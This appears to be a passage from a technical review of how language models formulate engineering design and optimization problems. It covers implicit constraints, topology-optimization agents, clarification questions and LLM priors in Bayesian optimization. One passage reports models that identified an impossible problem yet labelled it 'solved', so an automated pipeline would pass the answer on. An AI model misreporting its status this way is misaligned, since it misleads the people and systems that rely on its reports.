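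Over-activation also affects models that grade answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers, first giving it a description of the constraint from the Active version. It graded every answer correctly where the constraint held, but marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong where it did not. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes. A critic with a fixed checklist could fail in the same way. If "must not tip over" is on the list, the critic may mark down a stand that screws to the desk.

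### Constraints a model holds but does not use

A model can contain knowledge of a constraint and still not use it, as when GPT-4 failed to apply what it had on the quadcopter's controller voltage. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for this gap between knowledge and use inside two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether the prompt was an Active or a Removed version. On scenarios left out of its training, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, so the hidden states contained information that separated the two cases. But the strength of the probe's signal was only weakly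 related to how far the model leaned towards the right answer, with rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22.

They then tested whether the information could change the answer, using a technique called activation patching:

1. They ran the model on a prompt that stated the constraint explicitly and saved the hidden state at one layer.
2. They ran it on the Active prompt, which left the constraint unstated, and overwrote the hidden state at that layer with the saved one.
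3. They measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer.

In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the log-odds from 1.40 to 7.78, which multiplies the odds by about 590. It lowered the log-odds on Removed prompts by only 0.84, so it did not simply push every answer towards caution. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch barely changed the Active log-odds (−0.07).

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to route it to the decision. The result for Qwen3-14B supports this, but the probe results are weaker evidence than they look. The study took its scenarios from HOB before the validated CORE-100 pairs existed, and the two versions of a HOB scenario differ in more than the constraint, so a probe could partly be recognising phrases such as "gift card". The probe for GPT-OSS-20B already reached 82% two layers into the model, which fits that explanation. The patching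 figures are averages, and these already favoured the right answer before the patch, so they do not show how many wrong answers the patch corrected.

The study also reports that every prompt tested sharply increased over-activation, whereas the changes on CORE-100 were mostly small. The CORE-100 figures deserve more weight on this point because the study used one language model to grade all the answers, and when Li and colleagues checked that grader against people, agreement was lowest on questions without the constraint.

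Designers usually can't patch a model's hidden states, but they can state the constraint if someone has already noticed it. CORE-100 tested this by adding either a clause that stated the constraint, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", or an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. Stating the constraint raised accuracy by 0.16 more than the irrelevant clause did for Llama 4 Scout, and by 0.12 more for GPT-OSS-120B. The gain was 0.07 or less for most of the other models, which missed fewer constraints to begin with.

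### Evidence from engineering

Engineering studies have mostly measured related abilities, such as spotting a bad design or obeying constraints that the task states.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing implicit constraints. The researchers asked GPT-4o and three locally run models 20 questions about the intentions behind designs. Some questions contained an absurdity, such as a far too powerful motor, to see whether the model would object. They asked each question several times and scored only the worst answer, giving 1 if it met the standard of a senior engineer, 0.5 if it met that of a junior engineer, and 0 if it was wrong.

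Of the five categories, the models had the lowest average score in recognising absurd designs. GPT-4o scored 0.38, two of the local models scored 0.25, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63. GPT-4o scored 0.88 at explaining why a design was the way it was, so it could justify sensible choices but still fail to object to absurd ones. Heesch and colleagues also noticed that the models seldom rejected a proposal outright and tended instead to extend the use case until the proposal made sense, which makes them less useful as critics.

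Each category has about four questions, so half a point on one question moves a score by about 0.13. All four models are also old now. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), with over 57,000 items from nine fields, rates frontier models as reliable supplementary tools and finds steep drops in performance only in much smaller models. But answering an engineering question well is a different skill from noticing that the question is absurd.

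Models also miss constraints that are stated in the problem. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, generated versions of ten standard optimisation problems and altered them in three ways. Accuracy changed little when they made the wording more difficult or added a constant to the objective, though the constant is a mild test because it doesn't change the best solution. Accuracy dropped clearly when they added one or two simple constraints, whether the model reasoned in text or wrote code for a solver. In a knapsack problem, for example, the added constraints were that the traveller had to take exactly one of two items and that taking a third item reduced the capacity by 2 kg.

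The added rules hardly changed the mathematical difficulty. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and found formulations that left out constraints. They suggest that the models fall back on the textbook version of a problem, which appears often in training data. This qualifies the previous section's finding that naming a problem's class helped a model recall unstated rules. The name helps with the constraints usual for that class, but the model may still miss the unusual ones that distinguish a real design problem from the textbook version.

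In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in complete designs. Their benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks from nine fields, including structures, robots and circuits. Each prompt gives the requirements in detail, and for most tasks a simulation or test script checks the result. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. The researchers labelled the errors in the failed designs of three models. Violations of stated constraints made up 32% of the labelled errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

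Another of their categories, over-reliance on prior knowledge, is the closest match in these studies to over-activation. It covers memorised or textbook solutions that a model applied without adapting them to the task, and it accounted for 10.5% to 18.8% of the labels for the three models. A solution carried over from another problem can bring that problem's requirements with it, but the category also includes solutions that don't fit for other reasons, so the share due to invented constraints is unknown.

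When Guo and colleagues returned the evaluation results to o3 and asked for a better design, its pass rate on a subset of 71 tasks rose substantially, reaching nearly 60% after ten rounds. However, an evaluation script can only detect violations of requirements that someone has written into it.

### From errands to a phone stand

The questions in CORE-100 are not design tasks, so applying its results to design depends on assumptions. One is that a stated objective distracts a model from an unstated requirement in the way that a short distance does. This is plausible, given that GPT-4's code shrank a table to make it stable. Another is that error rates stay similar when the format changes. Under-activation is probably more common in design, because CORE-100 gives the model the cautious option, while a design brief leaves it to come up with the constraint unaided. CORE-100 also excludes scenarios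 on which people disagreed, and designers often disagree about requirements. Both kinds of error probably occur in design too, but the CORE-100 percentages can't be used to estimate how often.

Over-activation can make the phone stand heavier than it needs to be. Suppose the language model correctly adds b ≥ 55 mm so that the stand doesn't tip, but then adds b ≥ 90 mm so that it can also hold a tablet, which the designer never wanted. The optimiser returns a base of 90 mm and a mass of 180 g, when the designer would have been happy with 110 g.

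Leaving out the stability constraint made the stand 70 g too light, and inventing the tablet constraint made it 70 g too heavy. The missing constraint becomes obvious as soon as somebody puts a phone on the stand, but the invented one may never be noticed because the heavier stand still holds the phone. An invented constraint can also hide a missing one. If the model had added the tablet and forgotten about tipping, the stand would still have been stable, and the model would have passed a test for tipping.

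Scoring a design's quality as well as its feasibility reveals the waste. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in professional engineering software, first checks whether an optimised design is feasible and then scores how well it meets its specifications. Under this scheme, the 180 g stand would pass the feasibility checks but lose marks for its mass.

Pairs of design briefs would distinguish missed constraints from invented ones, as CORE-100 does for errands. One brief could ask for a free-standing phone stand and the other for a stand that screws to the desk and can't tip. A model that applies the stability rule only when it is needed would produce a 55 mm base for the first and a 20 mm base for the second. A model that always applies the rule would produce a 55 mm base for both, and only the second brief would reveal the error.

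A designer with a single brief can drop each constraint in turn and run the solver again. Dropping the tablet rule saves 70 g, which is a good reason to ask where the rule came from. But the saving doesn't prove the rule is wrong, because dropping the genuine stability rule also saves 70 g once the tablet rule is gone.

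## Turning a designer's words into a problem a solver can run

A language model can also misread the requirements the designer did write down. Before a solver can run, words such as "bolted", "downward" and "as light as practical" have to become positions, directions and numbers.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, studied this step with AgenticTO, an agent (a language model that works by calling software tools) that sets up topology optimization problems from written briefs. AgenticTO's language model fills in a form, whereas the one Wilhelm and colleagues used drafted formulas for a designer to revise.

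### From a sentence to a force

One brief describes a motor mount that the optimiser carves out of an aluminium block. The motor stands on a pad in the middle of the top face, and the pad "carries 2 kN downward and 0.8 kN sideways (+x) from belt tension".

The y axis points up, so the agent turns these words into a force of (800, −2000, 0) N on a 40 mm square. The software divides the block into small cubes, called elements, and shares the force equally among the element corners, or nodes, inside the square. The brief specifies 1 mm elements, so the square contains 41 × 41 = 1,681 nodes, and each takes about 1.2 N of the downward force.

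Even this sentence is ambiguous. Yang and Wang point out that an engineer may read such forces as two separate cases. Their form allows only one case, so the agent combines the forces into a single force of 2,154 N, about 22° from the vertical.

The rest of the brief goes into the form in the same way:

| In the brief | In the specification |
|---|---|
| A block of 160 × 60 × 120 mm | The domain, with one corner at the origin |
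| Aluminium 6061 | A Young's modulus (the stiffness of the material) of about 69,000 N/mm², which the agent has to know |
| Four bolts through the bottom face, each with a 24 mm washer | Four supports that cannot move in any direction |
| A solid boss around each bolt and a solid pad under the motor | Four cylinders and a box that the optimiser must keep |
| A volume fraction of 0.2 | Material in at most 20% of the volume open to design |

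Other briefs also include keep-out regions, such as a duct or the space around a handle, where the optimiser may not place material.

The brief contains no goal. AgenticTO supplies the only one it can handle, which is to make the structure as stiff as possible by minimising its compliance:

C = fᵀu

Here f lists the forces on the nodes and u lists how far the nodes move, so the compliance C is small when the loaded nodes barely move. In one high-resolution run, the mount reached a compliance of about 3.9 N mm. Dividing this by the 2,154 N load shows that the loaded nodes moved less than 0.002 mm on average in the direction of the force.

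### Match, solvability and soundness

AgenticTO keeps three separate records of a finished run. Users can check the specification against the brief, use the results of 13 fixed rules to judge whether the problem has a solution, and use the solver's certificate to judge whether the numerical answer is sound.

Nine of the rules can block the solver. They do so when:

- a support or a load touches no nodes;
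- the supports leave the part free to slide or turn;
- most of the load falls on points that cannot move;
- a support or load lies entirely inside a keep-out region;
- the same element has to be both solid and empty;
- the optimiser has nothing left to design;
- the computer cannot build the grid or fit the problem in memory.

The other four only give warnings or information, for example that a required feature is too thin for the grid.

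The certificate concerns the solver's result. The design must have stopped changing, the amount of material must be within 0.001 of the specified fraction, and the solid and empty regions must be intact. The forces must also balance:

‖f − Ku‖ / ‖f‖ ≤ 10⁻⁵

The matrix K relates movements to forces, so the left side is the share of the load that the computed movements don't account for. Two other conditions concern the computer's memory.

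A brief for a valve bracket shows why the certificate is not enough. The load enters through a pad inside a region that must stay clear for the valve's handle. No design can work, and one of the rules blocks the problem. When Yang and Wang switched the rules off, the solver converged and the result passed the whole certificate. The load was resting on empty elements, which keep a tiny artificial stiffness so that the equations can be solved, and the compliance was about 380 million times that of a corrected version.

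A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the solver used the designer's settings. For the motor mount, AgenticTO replaced the designer's 1 mm elements with 73.7 million elements of 0.25 mm. The optimiser smooths the design over a radius of 1.2 elements, so the radius shrank from 1.2 mm to 0.3 mm, which allowed finer details than the designer had accepted. All 14 designs that AgenticTO released in full test sessions used a finer grid than specified.

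Some impossible problems break no rule, so the language model has to flag them. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can do this with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is valid, and a changed value or assumption makes the other impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards.

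Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies combined. In 11 of those 12, the model described the flaw and answered a corrected problem but gave the status as "solved", so a program that reads only the status would pass the answer on.

Yang and Wang then retested four models, this time allowing them to mark a problem as "flawed" if they gave a reason. Rejections rose significantly in three of them, but the number of valid problems solved also fell in three.

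### Fifty briefs

AgenticTO's own test has 50 briefs. Forty are complete, seven lack a fact that changes the design, and three are impossible. The briefs are easier than ordinary designer talk because most already give coordinates, a volume fraction and an element size. A correct specification must produce the same supports, loads and regions as a reference specification, or an accepted alternative, on a common grid. The correct response to an impossible brief is to refuse it.

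Yang and Wang compared several procedures. In the simplest, the model writes the whole form in one reply and may refuse. In another, it builds the problem with geometry tools, which let it check the nodes it has selected and view a picture of the setup. In that version, the model may not ask questions and has to assume whatever is missing. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, and some also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

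| Procedure | GPT-6.1-Sol: right | Wrong but delivered | Questions | Opus 5.5: right | Wrong but delivered | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37 | 1 | – | 42 | 8 | – |
| Text, with retries after format errors | 42 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Geometry tools, no questions | 44 | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| Geometry tools and questions | 50 | 0 | 59 | 46 | 4 | 7 |
| Questions only about the model's own assumptions | 47 | 3 | 6 | 47 | 3 | 5 |

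A program without a language model got nine right.

Geometry tools raised GPT-6.1-Sol's score from 37 to 44, but most of this gain probably came from valid formatting. Six of the eight failures that the tools corrected were invalid forms, such as a washer entered as a cylinder of zero length. Retries after format errors alone raised the text-only version's score to 42.

The version with tools also delivered six wrong specifications as finished, compared with one from the text-only version. The increase is partly due to the instructions, which let the text-only version refuse an incomplete brief but required the version with tools to guess. It guessed acceptably on two of the seven incomplete briefs and wrongly on five. The sixth error was on a complete brief.

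All six wrong specifications passed the rules. A force in the wrong direction is still a valid force, and the rules cannot compare it with what the designer intended. To measure this limit, Yang and Wang inserted faults into 47 correct specifications. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written for, but only 21 of 226 that changed the designer's problem. They caught none of the reversed forces, the forces multiplied by 1,000 or the altered volume fractions.

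Some of the wrong guesses had severe effects. The brief for a gearbox bracket leaves out which axis points up, and a wrong guess produced a design with almost no material to carry the intended load. Another misreading raised compliance by 164%. Three others led to designs that used 3% to 10% more material than intended and appeared up to 2.5% stiffer than the correct ones.

### How an extra pad changes the material budget

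The volume fraction v applies only to the elements that the optimiser can change. Solid regions that it must keep come on top. If the whole block has volume V and the kept regions have volume S, the most material the design can use is

v(V − S) + S = vV + (1 − v)S

Each cubic millimetre of an unrequested pad therefore adds 1 − v cubic millimetres to the budget.

The error on the complete brief, for a television wall bracket, was of this kind. The brief specified a block of 300 × 200 × 40 mm and a volume fraction of 0.15, which allows 360,000 mm³ of material. The television hangs on a mounting plate that covers part of the end face. GPT-6.1-Sol made the plate and the areas around the screws permanently solid, which the designer had not requested. If the plate were 5 mm thick, it would take up 100 × 40 × 5 = 20,000 mm³ and raise the material budget by 17,000 mm³, or 4.7%. The extra metal can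 make the bracket stiffer, so the misread design could score better if designs were compared on stiffness alone.

Whether this was a misreading is debatable, since a mounting plate must be made of some material. Wang judged the specification wrong and Yang accepted it.

The two authors also judged the other disputed specifications, and no independent engineer has checked them. Wang went through 41 disputed outputs knowing which procedure and model had produced each one. Yang then repeated the work without that information and agreed with Wang on 33. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Five of the eight disagreements were about square supports in place of round washers, and a square as wide as the washer has about 27% more area.

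The main pattern doesn't depend on these verdicts. Before any were applied, working with tools had already produced more correct specifications than text alone (42 against 37) and delivered more wrong ones (eight against one). The exact scores are less certain. Opus 5.5's text-only score ranges from 37 to 44 depending on whose verdicts count. Opus 5.5 also drafted the briefs and reference answers, which may favour it.

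### Asking instead of guessing

When GPT-6.1-Sol was allowed to ask questions, it got all 50 briefs right. With each question it offered two to four concrete options, and a script with access to the reference answer picked the one that matched. If none did, the script supplied the missing fact. In one brief, the designer wants a camera mount "as light as practical" but doesn't give the volume fraction, which is 0.15 in the reference answer. In later tests without that answer, the models' guesses resulted in 33% to 38% more material than intended.

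GPT-6.1-Sol asked 14 of its 59 questions about the seven incomplete briefs. It asked the other 45 about 26 of the 40 complete briefs, and these led to a correction in only one, the television bracket. The perfect score is also an upper limit, because the script always had the answer and a real engineer may be unsure or wrong.

Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions and delivered four wrong specifications. In two, it guessed a load that it could have asked about. In the other two, it gave forces in kilonewtons but left the Young's modulus in N/mm², which made the material 1,000 times too stiff. Being able to ask questions is little help with unit errors like these, because the model hasn't noticed them.

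Yang and Wang also had the models label each item as stated, derived or assumed. In a version without questions, GPT-6.1-Sol labelled something as assumed in the faulty part of all eight wrong specifications, but it also labelled design choices as assumed in 25 of the 39 correct ones. Allowing questions only about assumed items cut the number of questions from 59 to six, but three errors returned. In all three, GPT-6.1-Sol had labelled the faulty item as assumed but did not ask about it.

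A better rule might be to ask only when the answer would change the design. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, turn this into a calculation. They list the possible readings of an incomplete problem and compute the best design they can find for each one. The loss of a design d under reading t is

ℓ(d, t) = C_t(d) / V_t − 1

where C_t(d) is the design's compliance under that reading and V_t is the best compliance found for it. If one design has a loss of at most 5% under every remaining reading, the system accepts it without asking. Otherwise it asks the question whose least helpful answer would leave the smallest worst-case loss.

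Comparing the best compliance under each reading would not be enough, as an example with two springs shows. The springs share one unit of material, x for the first and 1 − x for the second, and an unknown number θ between 0 and 1 sets the loads:

C = θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³

The best choice is always x = θ, which gives C = 1 whatever θ is. The value of θ still matters, because a design made for θ = 0.5 has a compliance of 3.29 if θ is really 0.2, which is 229% worse than necessary.

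Yang and Wang tested the method on 36 incompletely described problems from published papers. In 26 of them, the design for the most obvious reading failed under at least one other reading. Asking about every detail took 188 questions, while the method took 105, not counting the questions about load direction, sign and material budget that it always asks. The tests did not involve a language model. They wrote the lists of readings themselves and simulated correct answers, so the method does not protect against a reading that nobody has listed.

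### An agent that asks before it draws

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, trained a language model to decide when to ask the user for clarification. Their system, ProCAD, turns a written description into a short program that draws a three-dimensional part. One agent reads the description and either accepts it or sends the user a single set of questions. If the user leaves out the radius of an inner circle, for example, the agent asks for it. The agent then writes a complete description, which a second agent turns into the program.

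The aim is to maximise

R = −CD − λ × (cost of the conversation)

CD is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far points on the drawn surface lie from the nearest points on the intended one, and vice versa. The weight λ sets how much a question must improve accuracy to be worth asking. Yuan and colleagues trained both agents, each a small model with seven billion parameters, to imitate examples instead of training them directly on this formula.

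Yuan and colleagues made the clarification examples by having GPT-5-mini take complete descriptions and remove a dimension or add a contradictory one. They kept an altered description only if it made the drawn part at least ten times less accurate. They also included complete descriptions so that the agent would learn when not to ask.

| Clarifying agent | Drawing agent | Mean CD (× 1,000) | Median CD (× 1,000) | Programs that failed |
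|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ProCAD | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

The two clarifying agents have the same median, so ProCAD's advantage over Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from avoiding a minority of very bad parts. ProCAD's agent was trained on the kinds of damage in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model.

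Another language model played the user in these tests, but Yuan and colleagues also ran a smaller trial on 100 parts in which people wrote the ambiguous descriptions and answered the questions. ProCAD still had a much lower mean distance than Sonnet 4.5 (1.28 against 9.72), but 12.2% of the programs failed with each clarifying agent. The people had the complete description and a picture, so they could look up every dimension and answer more easily than a designer who hasn't yet decided on a radius.

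### Writing the goal itself

AgenticTO always has the same goal, but in other tasks the goal has to come from the designer's words. Saraev, Erben and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Language-to-Objective Synthesis for Optofluidic Assembly*, arrange microscopic particles in a liquid. A scanning laser gently heats the liquid, creating currents that carry the particles. The user describes a pattern, and a language model writes an objective f(A), a short function of the list A of particle positions that is lower the closer the particles are to the pattern. A solver then chooses laser paths that reduce f.

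One request was for three hexagons that touch but don't overlap. The objective that the language model wrote has three parts:

- **Shape.** It gives the hexagons sides of length s and places their centres at (0, 0), (1.5s, 0.87s) and (3s, 0). Neighbouring centres are then √3 × s apart, which is exactly the distance at which two hexagons share an edge.
- **Spacing.** It spreads target points evenly along the 18 edges, with nearly the same number on each.
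- **Assignment.** It matches the particles to the target points and measures how far away they are. This distance is the number that the solver reduces.

The result fits the request, but so would other patterns. The first and third hexagons touch the middle one but not each other. Placing the third centre at (0, √3 × s) would have made all three touch one another, and the user didn't specify which arrangement was right. The list of 18 edges also includes each of the two shared edges twice, so they attract about twice as many particles as the others.

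For a square, the language model wrote an objective that rewards equal sides and right angles but sets no coordinates, so the position, rotation and size are free. In a real experiment, a disturbance pushed the particles into a triangle, and they formed a square again within a few control cycles. The new square differed slightly in size and angle, and another run produced one with about half the area. This freedom is useful if any square will do, but a designer who needs a particular size has to ask for it.

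With more than ten rated examples in the prompt, the first attempt's success rate in simulation was usually above 50%, ranging from over 85% for simple shapes to about 40% for complex arrangements. OpenAI's o3 model judged success by comparing the final pattern with the request.

### The right value from the wrong problem

A wrong formulation can still give the right result. Suppose a language model leaves out the 100 mm upper limit on the phone stand's base. Minimising mass still returns 55 mm and 110 g, as the correct formulation does, because the missing limit doesn't affect that answer. If the designer later maximises the stability margin instead, the base grows indefinitely.

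A weakened rule can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a shelf must have exactly two brackets, but the model writes "at most two". A solver maximizing strength uses two brackets anyway, so the optimal value is still correct. The error shows up if the goal is to minimize cost, because the solver then uses no brackets.

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 6,292 formulations written by 13 language models. Tests usually count a formulation as correct if its optimal value matches a reference value. Depending on the model, up to 31.1% of the formulations that passed this test still contained an error. Only 92 formulations had a wrong objective, while 1,126 had errors in their variables, such as allowing fractions where only whole numbers make sense.

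Li and colleagues instead check that the mathematical model matches the problem description and that the program matches the model. Their system, OptArgus, assigns separate agents to objectives, variables, constraints and code, then merges their findings into a short report. Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single prompt that covered all the checks.

The single prompt reported at least one error in 52% of 484 correct formulations, compared with 15% for OptArgus. On 1,266 formulations with one inserted error, OptArgus named the exact type of error first in 40% of cases, compared with 34% for the single prompt.

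## Using the model's guesses as starting beliefs in a numerical search

The solvers in the previous sections had equations that a computer could use to evaluate each candidate. Many designs have no such equations, or only ones that take very long to solve. Someone has to build a prototype or run a simulation for hours to evaluate one of these designs, and the budget may cover only 20 or 30 tests.

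Bayesian optimization, a search method for this situation, uses a statistical model of past results to choose each new test. A language model's commonsense prior could help most at the start, when there are hardly any results. Measurements can correct a wrong belief, so it is also easier to undo than an invented constraint such as b ≥ 90 mm.

### Choosing the next test

The statistical model is called a surrogate because it stands in for tests that nobody has run. For each design x, it gives a mean μ(x), which is the estimated result, and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the results of similar designs as correlated. Testing one design therefore changes the estimates for similar designs much more than those for very different ones.

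Suppose a designer scores phone stands out of 100 by building each one and having people use it for a day. The designer is choosing between base depths of 30, 60 and 90 mm. Their true scores, unknown to the designer, are 20, 80 and 50, because the shortest base tips over and the longest takes up too much of the desk. Before any test, the surrogate has a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 for every depth. The correlation between scores is 0.5 for depths 30 mm apart and 0.25 for depths 60 mm apart.

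After one noise-free test of a design x₁ with result y₁, the estimates become

μ(x) = m(x) + ρ (y₁ − m(x₁))

σ(x) = s √(1 − ρ²)

Here m is the prior mean, s is the prior standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between x and x₁. The designer tests 30 mm and gets 20, which is 30 points below the estimate. The estimate for 60 mm drops by half of that, to 35, and the estimate for 90 mm drops by a quarter of it, to 42.5.

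An acquisition function then turns μ and σ into one number for each untested design, and the search tests the design with the highest number. A common choice is expected improvement:

EI(x) = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − y*) / σ

Here y* is the best result so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. EI is the average gain over y*, counting a worse result as no gain. A design can have a high EI because its estimate is high or very uncertain. In the example, EI is 17 points for 60 mm and 24 for 90 mm, so the search tests 90 mm next.

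### A good guess and a misplaced one

The most direct way to use a language model's guesses is as the prior mean. m(x) becomes the model's estimate for each design instead of 50 everywhere. The Gaussian process then only has to learn the residual, the difference between the real results and the guesses.

A good guess for the three depths might be 30, 70 and 50. A misplaced one might be 30, 40 and 80, from a model that has a tablet in mind. This is how each affects the choice after the first test:

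| Prior mean for 30, 60 and 90 mm | EI at 60 mm | EI at 90 mm | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 50, 50, 50 | 17 | 24 | 90 mm, which scores 50 |
| Good: 30, 70, 50 | 45 | 28 | 60 mm, which scores 80 |
| Misplaced: 30, 40, 80 | 17 | 58 | 90 mm, which scores 50 |

The good guess saves a test. The misplaced one leads to the same choice as the flat prior, but it does harm one step later. With the flat prior, the estimate for 60 mm is now 38 and EI is 1.9 points. With the misplaced prior, the two results were 10 and 30 points below the guesses, so the surrogate lowers its estimate for 60 mm from 40 to 24, which leaves an EI of only 0.3. A designer who stops testing when EI falls below one point would then keep the 90 mm stand and never build the best one.

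### Guessing where the best design lies

A language model can also leave the scores alone and only indicate where the best design probably lies. The guess is then a function π(x) that is higher where the best design is more likely to be. The search multiplies it into the acquisition function:

EI(x) × π(x)^(β/t)

Here t is the number of tests so far, and β sets the initial strength of the guess. As t grows, the exponent approaches zero and the factor approaches 1 for every design. Suppose π is 0.8 at one depth and 0.1 at another, and β is 3. The first depth gets 512 times the weight of the second after one test, 8 times after three, and 1.2 times after thirty.

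In *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs*, Karagözlü, Sonker and colleagues (2026) built π by repeatedly asking a language model for a few promising designs and placing a bell-shaped bump on each. On four tasks that involved tuning a machine-learning program, they compared this with asking the model to predict values, collecting both kinds of guess before running any tests. The predicted values were very noisy, even though the researchers averaged repeated answers before using them as the prior mean. The guesses about location clustered near the best settings and led to a substantially better search.

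This comparison changes both the kind of belief and how it enters the search, because the values entered through the prior mean and the locations through the acquisition function. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) varied the two separately in *HAPBO*, and both mattered. When every belief entered through the acquisition function, structured descriptions of good regions worked better than the language model's direct scores, provided the belief was accurate. When the description stayed the same, multiplying the acquisition function worked better than changing the prior mean.

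In their system, HapBO, the language model writes its belief in a fixed vocabulary of peaks, trends, trade-off lines and regions to avoid. An ordinary program turns this description into π. The language model runs only before the search begins and uses about 15,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for a tuning task. LLAMBO, an earlier system that calls a language model throughout the search, used about 80,000 tokens per test.

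### A familiar function with its optimum moved

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, went further and replaced the Gaussian process with a language model, which predicted each candidate's value from the results so far. They measured uncertainty by how improbable the digits of each prediction were under the model.

They first tried GPT-4o on the Branin function, a standard test case with two variables, which the prompt called only an unknown function. They also made a version with a similar shape but its optimum in a different place. They chose starting points for this version where the two functions had nearly the same values, so the early results looked like Branin's.

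On the usual version, GPT-4o got closer to the optimum than a Gaussian process did with the same number of tests. This advantage disappeared on an altered version with the optimum moved. Lei and Cooper conclude that such priors hurt when they don't match the problem, although the result they describe is only a lost advantage. A warning in the prompt that many different surfaces could fit the data helped on the altered version.

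A language model's success on a famous function may also come partly from memory. When Giroux and colleagues gave models the names of synthetic test functions, the models recalled the optimum exactly, which they did not do on any of the real tasks.

Lei and Cooper's battery task is closer to real design work. The variables were the thickness and porosity of a battery's positive electrode, and the score rewarded high energy density in both slow and fast discharge. Of the 200 designs the researchers simulated, only five scored at least 0.95, and 170 scored 0.20 or less. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the variable names and the scoring formula. Each search began with three known results and could run 20 more tests.

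| Method | Average shortfall from the best design | Runs that found the best design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with a physics hint | 0.05 | 8 of 10 |
| SMAC3, a standard method | 0.06 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 without the hint | 0.13 | 5 of 10 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | – |
| Gaussian process | 0.27 | – |

The hint was that low porosity helps in slow discharge, while porosity and transport pathways matter more in fast discharge. It did not reveal any good designs, and Lei and Cooper think GPT-5.4 may already have known its content. If so, the hint was a reminder, as with the quadcopter's controller voltage. Ten runs are too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 with the hint was better than SMAC3, but both did much better than the Gaussian process.

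A short hint from a person also made a large difference in one of Giroux and colleagues' tasks, finding where to stimulate a rat's motor cortex to move particular muscles. A prior based only on the language model's knowledge did not improve on ordinary Bayesian optimization. Adding one sentence from an expert let the search match the ordinary method's final result in less than half as many tests.

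Another drawback of using a language model as the surrogate is that its predictions can depend on the order in which it receives the results, whereas a Gaussian process with fixed settings gives the same estimates in any order. Lei and Cooper found this order dependence, and also found that the language model's predictions changed when they asked for all the values in one reply instead of one at a time.

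### Suggestions that ignore the results

A language model can also suggest the next design to test. To do this well throughout a search, it has to learn from the results of earlier tests. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) examines whether it does.

The researchers used an agent that chooses genes to switch off in cells, looking for those with a strong effect. In each of five rounds, the agent picked 128 genes from a set of more than 18,000. In one version, it received the true results after each round. In the other, they shuffled the results among the genes, which made the feedback useless.

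Shuffling the results made no consistent difference on five datasets. On one of them, the agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59 effective genes with true results and 58 with shuffled ones. The pattern was the same with two small open-weight models. The agent's choices evidently came from the models' prior knowledge.

Standard methods made better use of the results than the agent did. Gupta and colleagues took numerical descriptions of the genes from the small models that ran the agent and gave them to two such methods. A simple linear method found more effective genes than the agent in eight of ten comparisons, and a Gaussian process did so in five. With descriptions made specifically for genes, the linear method also beat agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet on every dataset where they were compared.

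The language models' knowledge was still useful for deciding where to search. In a hybrid method, Claude 4 Sonnet named a few genes and a program tested their nearest neighbours. This method found 179 effective genes on one dataset, compared with 76 when the starting genes were random.

All of these models are old, and Karagözlü and colleagues' results suggest that later ones do use some feedback. They had GPT-OSS-20B revise its guesses about location after every test. On four tuning tasks, this worked better than keeping its first guesses. However, the model also received extra information, such as training losses, and the Gaussian process still handled the scores.

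Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, accept that a model's suggestions may become less useful as results accumulate. They pair the language model with a Gaussian process and offer three rules for handling a suggestion:

- The search follows the suggestion with a probability that falls towards zero over time, and otherwise uses the Gaussian process's choice.
- The search rejects the suggestion if its acquisition value is too far below the highest available. The tolerance shrinks over time.
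- The search provisionally assumes that the suggested design beats the surrogate's highest current estimate. It draws possible scores for the design from the surrogate and keeps those that fit the assumption. If there are any, it raises its estimates for similar designs. If there are none, it ignores the suggestion.

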